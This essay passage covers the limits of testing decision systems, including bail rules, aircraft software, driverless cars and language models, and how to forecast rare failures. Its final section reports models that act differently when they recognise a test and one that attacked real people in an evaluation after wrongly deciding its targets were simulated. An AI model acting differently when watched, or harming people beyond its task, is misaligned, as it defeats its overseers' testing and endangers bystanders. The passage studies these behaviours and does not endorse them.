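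Faster computers and larger samples can help when there are too many situations to test. They help much less when new kinds of situation arise, or when people disagree about which answers should be consistent with each other.

### More situations than anyone can check

Suppose a bail file records 30 features, each present or absent. There are about 1.07 billion possible files, and a program that decides 1,000 a second would finish them in 12 days. But finding contradictions requires comparing the decisions with each other, and there are about 580 million billion pairs of files. At 1,000 pairs a second, comparing them all would take 18 million years.

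Checking beliefs for consistency is just as hard. The most direct method is a truth table, with a row for every combination of true and false. In his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. It could not finish the table for 138 independent beliefs in 20 billion years.

Some methods avoid listing every row and are often fast, but no known method is fast in every case. The same is true of methods for checking whether probabilities are coherent. If *n* probabilities are coherent, some weighted average of at most *n* + 1 rows reproduces them. Anyone who has those rows and weights can confirm this quickly, but finding them is hard. George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that this problem is NP-complete. Cherniak concluded that rationality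 can't require people to remove all their inconsistencies, only some of them.

A tester can still find many contradictions with a few local checks, because a conflict often depends on only a few features. For example, a rule to release defendants who have never missed a hearing conflicts with a rule to hold those charged with violence, and this conflict depends on two features. Eight well-chosen files can include every combination of values for any two of the 30 features, so at least one will fall under both rules. Conflicts that depend on more features are harder to find. If one arises only when ten features take particular values, a tester who doesn't know those values needs at least 1,024 files to be sure of including that combination.

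Testers can also look for conflicts where they are most likely, such as between rules that different people wrote or between two methods of answering related questions. Andrews suggests having a second model propose new test problems based on how the first model has done so far.

These searches can find contradictions but can't show that none remain. Some requirements can't be tested at all. Continuity, for example, requires that a small enough change to an option never reverses a strict preference. Andrews notes that such conditions don't restrict preferences over a finite set of options, because an even smaller change is always possible.

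### Failures too rare to see

A system that passes all 300 test scenarios could still plausibly fail almost 1% of the time, which would be far too often for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider programs whose chance of failing on a 10-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. If a program failed at exactly that rate, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and they can rarely afford more than ten.

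Instead of waiting, testers might extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers fix its faults. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But the last faults would be so rare that finding the 23rd would take an average of 340,000 years.

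Testing is more practical for a system that receives few inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a day and testers can run each one in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. A program that advises on bail is closer to this case than an aircraft is. But someone must also judge whether each answer is right, which usually takes much longer than a tenth of a second. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are fairly modest.

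Testing driverless cars raises a similar problem. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing the same for the injury rate would take only about 4 million injury-free miles.

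Ten years later, Waymo's driverless taxis have driven nearly that far. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that they have covered 271 million miles and, by the company's count, had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But Kalra and Paddock were asking how to demonstrate safety before releasing the cars to consumers, and Waymo's taxis were already carrying passengers while they drove those miles.

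A language model can fail too rarely for any practical sample to detect and still fail regularly, because it answers so many requests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when failures are much rarer than one in *n*, a sample of *n* almost always contains none. The sample therefore can't distinguish a failure rate of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. At a billion requests a day, the model would fail every ten days on average at the higher rate and every 270 million years at the lower one.

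### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that records only passes and failures ignores near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a language model will misbehave in response to each query. That probability may be one in a million for a query the model has so far always handled safely. They then extrapolate the trend among the ten highest probabilities to a much larger number of queries.

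One way to forecast rare failures is to assume that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest failure probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the worst query in 10,000 will have a failure probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

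In one experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to predict how likely models were to give instructions for making dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

The method assumes that the trend continues beyond the sample and that queries in real use come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kinds of query, and they warn that attackers may adapt to the model. The forecast is also based on only ten queries, so it can vary from one sample to the next.

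The method also needs some sampled questions with a nonzero estimated probability of failure. Suppose a magistrate wrongly holds every defendant who falls under two conflicting rules and decides every other case correctly. Until one of those defendants appears in the sample, every estimated failure probability is zero, so there is no trend to extend. The method is therefore better suited to unstable behaviour, which produces occasional failures on many questions, than to a contradiction that always appears in one rare kind of case.

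Testers can search for such cases directly, as the chess auditors did when they altered positions to find worse failures. But Jones and colleagues note that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others because it covers the wrong inputs.

### A setting that changes

All these calculations assume that future cases will resemble the tested ones. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. If a company updates its cars' software or moves them to a city with different weather, the miles they drove before the change become weaker evidence of their safety.

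A change of setting can also create a contradiction without anyone changing a rule. Suppose a magistrate has one rule to release defendants if and only if they have a job, and another to release them if and only if they have a fixed address. If every past defendant had both or neither, the rules agree on every past file, so no test on those files will find a conflict. Then a factory closes, and the court starts to see defendants who have a fixed address but no job, for whom the two rules give opposite answers.

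If new kinds of case are rare, a tester can still put an upper limit on the rules' overall failure rate. Suppose the rules fail on at most 1% of familiar cases, and 5% of future cases are of a new kind. Even if the magistrate gets every case of a new kind wrong, the overall failure rate is at most 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%.

In a stable setting, the tester can estimate what share of future cases will be of a new kind. A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 uses the share of past cases whose kind has come up only once. If 20 of 1,000 files are the only ones of their kind, about 2% of future files will be of a new kind. But a new law or a factory closure could suddenly make this estimate far too low.

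The practical response is to use a system only in conditions like those of its tests and to keep monitoring it. Some driverless cars, for example, drive themselves only in certain conditions. A court could use a rule only for the offences it was tested on, and send other cases to a panel of judges. These limits make the system less open-ended, but they also remove some of the flexibility that may have been the reason for using it. They also depend on someone noticing when conditions change, which the personnel manager in the earlier example failed to do when the strongest candidates stopped applying.

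Monitoring can reveal changes that earlier tests could not predict. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability among real queries and using it to forecast how much longer a model can stay in use at low risk. Kalra and Paddock similarly call for regulations designed to evolve with the technology.

Consistency checks are useful for monitoring because they don't require waiting for outcomes. A court could run them on each day's decisions, including decisions to hold defendants. Outcome monitoring reveals a problem only after something has gone wrong, and only if someone can see the result.

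### Answers that may not need to agree

People sometimes disagree about whether two answers should be consistent with each other. A lawyer who argues for one defendant's release and later against a similar defendant's release may be representing different sides. Language models also take on roles when users ask them to, and the role can affect their answers. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving models specialist roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made their budget choices substantially less consistent.

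Differences in what people need can also look like contradictions. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 40% chance of a flood but pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it floods. The two numbers conflict if the price is taken as a measure of belief, but a dollar may be worth more to someone whose house has just flooded. The test of beliefs and choices described earlier uses standard expected utility theory, which doesn't allow the value of money to depend on circumstances in this way. Andrews describes weaker standards that do. A tester who adopts one will raise fewer false alarms but may miss some real mistakes.

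Testers can deal with much of this by stating which relation they assume and reporting the results under more than one standard. Their conclusions are then conditional. For example, the fines for safety violations and for violations of the bird law conflict only if worse offences should carry higher fines. Testers can also start with relations that almost everyone accepts, such as the one between a claim and its negation.

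### Calibrating without a standard

Consistency checks are most needed when nobody can find the right answers independently. Philosophers have asked whether anyone can tell how reliable a judgment is in those cases.

In 1998, Robert Cummins compared philosophers' intuitions with readings from a scientific instrument. People could check Galileo's telescope by pointing it at distant objects on Earth and then looking at them up close. Nobody can do the same for an intuition about whether it is wrong to push one person in front of a trolley to save five. Cummins argued that if philosophers had another way to find the answer, they would no longer need the intuition.

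One reply is that an independent check on some cases can support trust in others. Observers who had tested the telescope by looking at ships had some reason to trust what it showed of Jupiter's moons, which they couldn't visit. But this works only if the same instrument is reliable for both, and with moral dilemmas there may be no cases that can be checked independently. In 2012, Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues criticised parts of Cummins's argument and concluded that no good way to calibrate philosophical intuitions was available yet, but that one might be found.

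The history of thermometers shows how much people can learn without a standard. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault wanted to know which thermometers to trust at high temperatures, but he had none he already knew to be accurate. As the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Regnault reasoned that if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must agree.

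Mercury thermometers failed this test. Those made from different kinds of glass agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where their makers had set the scale, but differed by several degrees at much higher temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when Regnault varied the density of the air. He could therefore reject uncorrected mercury thermometers for high temperatures without knowing the true temperature in any of his experiments.

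But his comparisons couldn't prove that the air thermometers were right, since they might all have been wrong in the same way. Later in the century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature using the theory of heat instead of the behaviour of any particular substance. This gave physicists a separate reason to trust gas thermometers, and a way to correct their small errors.

Regnault's test was informative because he varied things that shouldn't have affected the readings, such as the type of glass. A tester can do the same with people's judgments by varying the order of the questions or the teachers they learned from. The philosophers whose views depended on the order of the dilemmas did badly on this kind of test. Judgments that stay the same under many such changes are more trustworthy, but they could still share an error that none of the changes affects.

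### Tests that a model recognises

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. Its good behaviour in those transcripts is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave if it thought the situation was real.

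A test can still be informative if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects it is being tested, which cheema calls "evaluation invariance". In the same post, cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little or no estimate of how much the model's suspicions change its behaviour. Testers could estimate this with a consistency check that gives the model pairs of scenarios differing only in how much they look like tests. But they would have to know that the model believed the realistic versions were real.

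Bad behaviour in a test remains important evidence. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an earlier model called Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.
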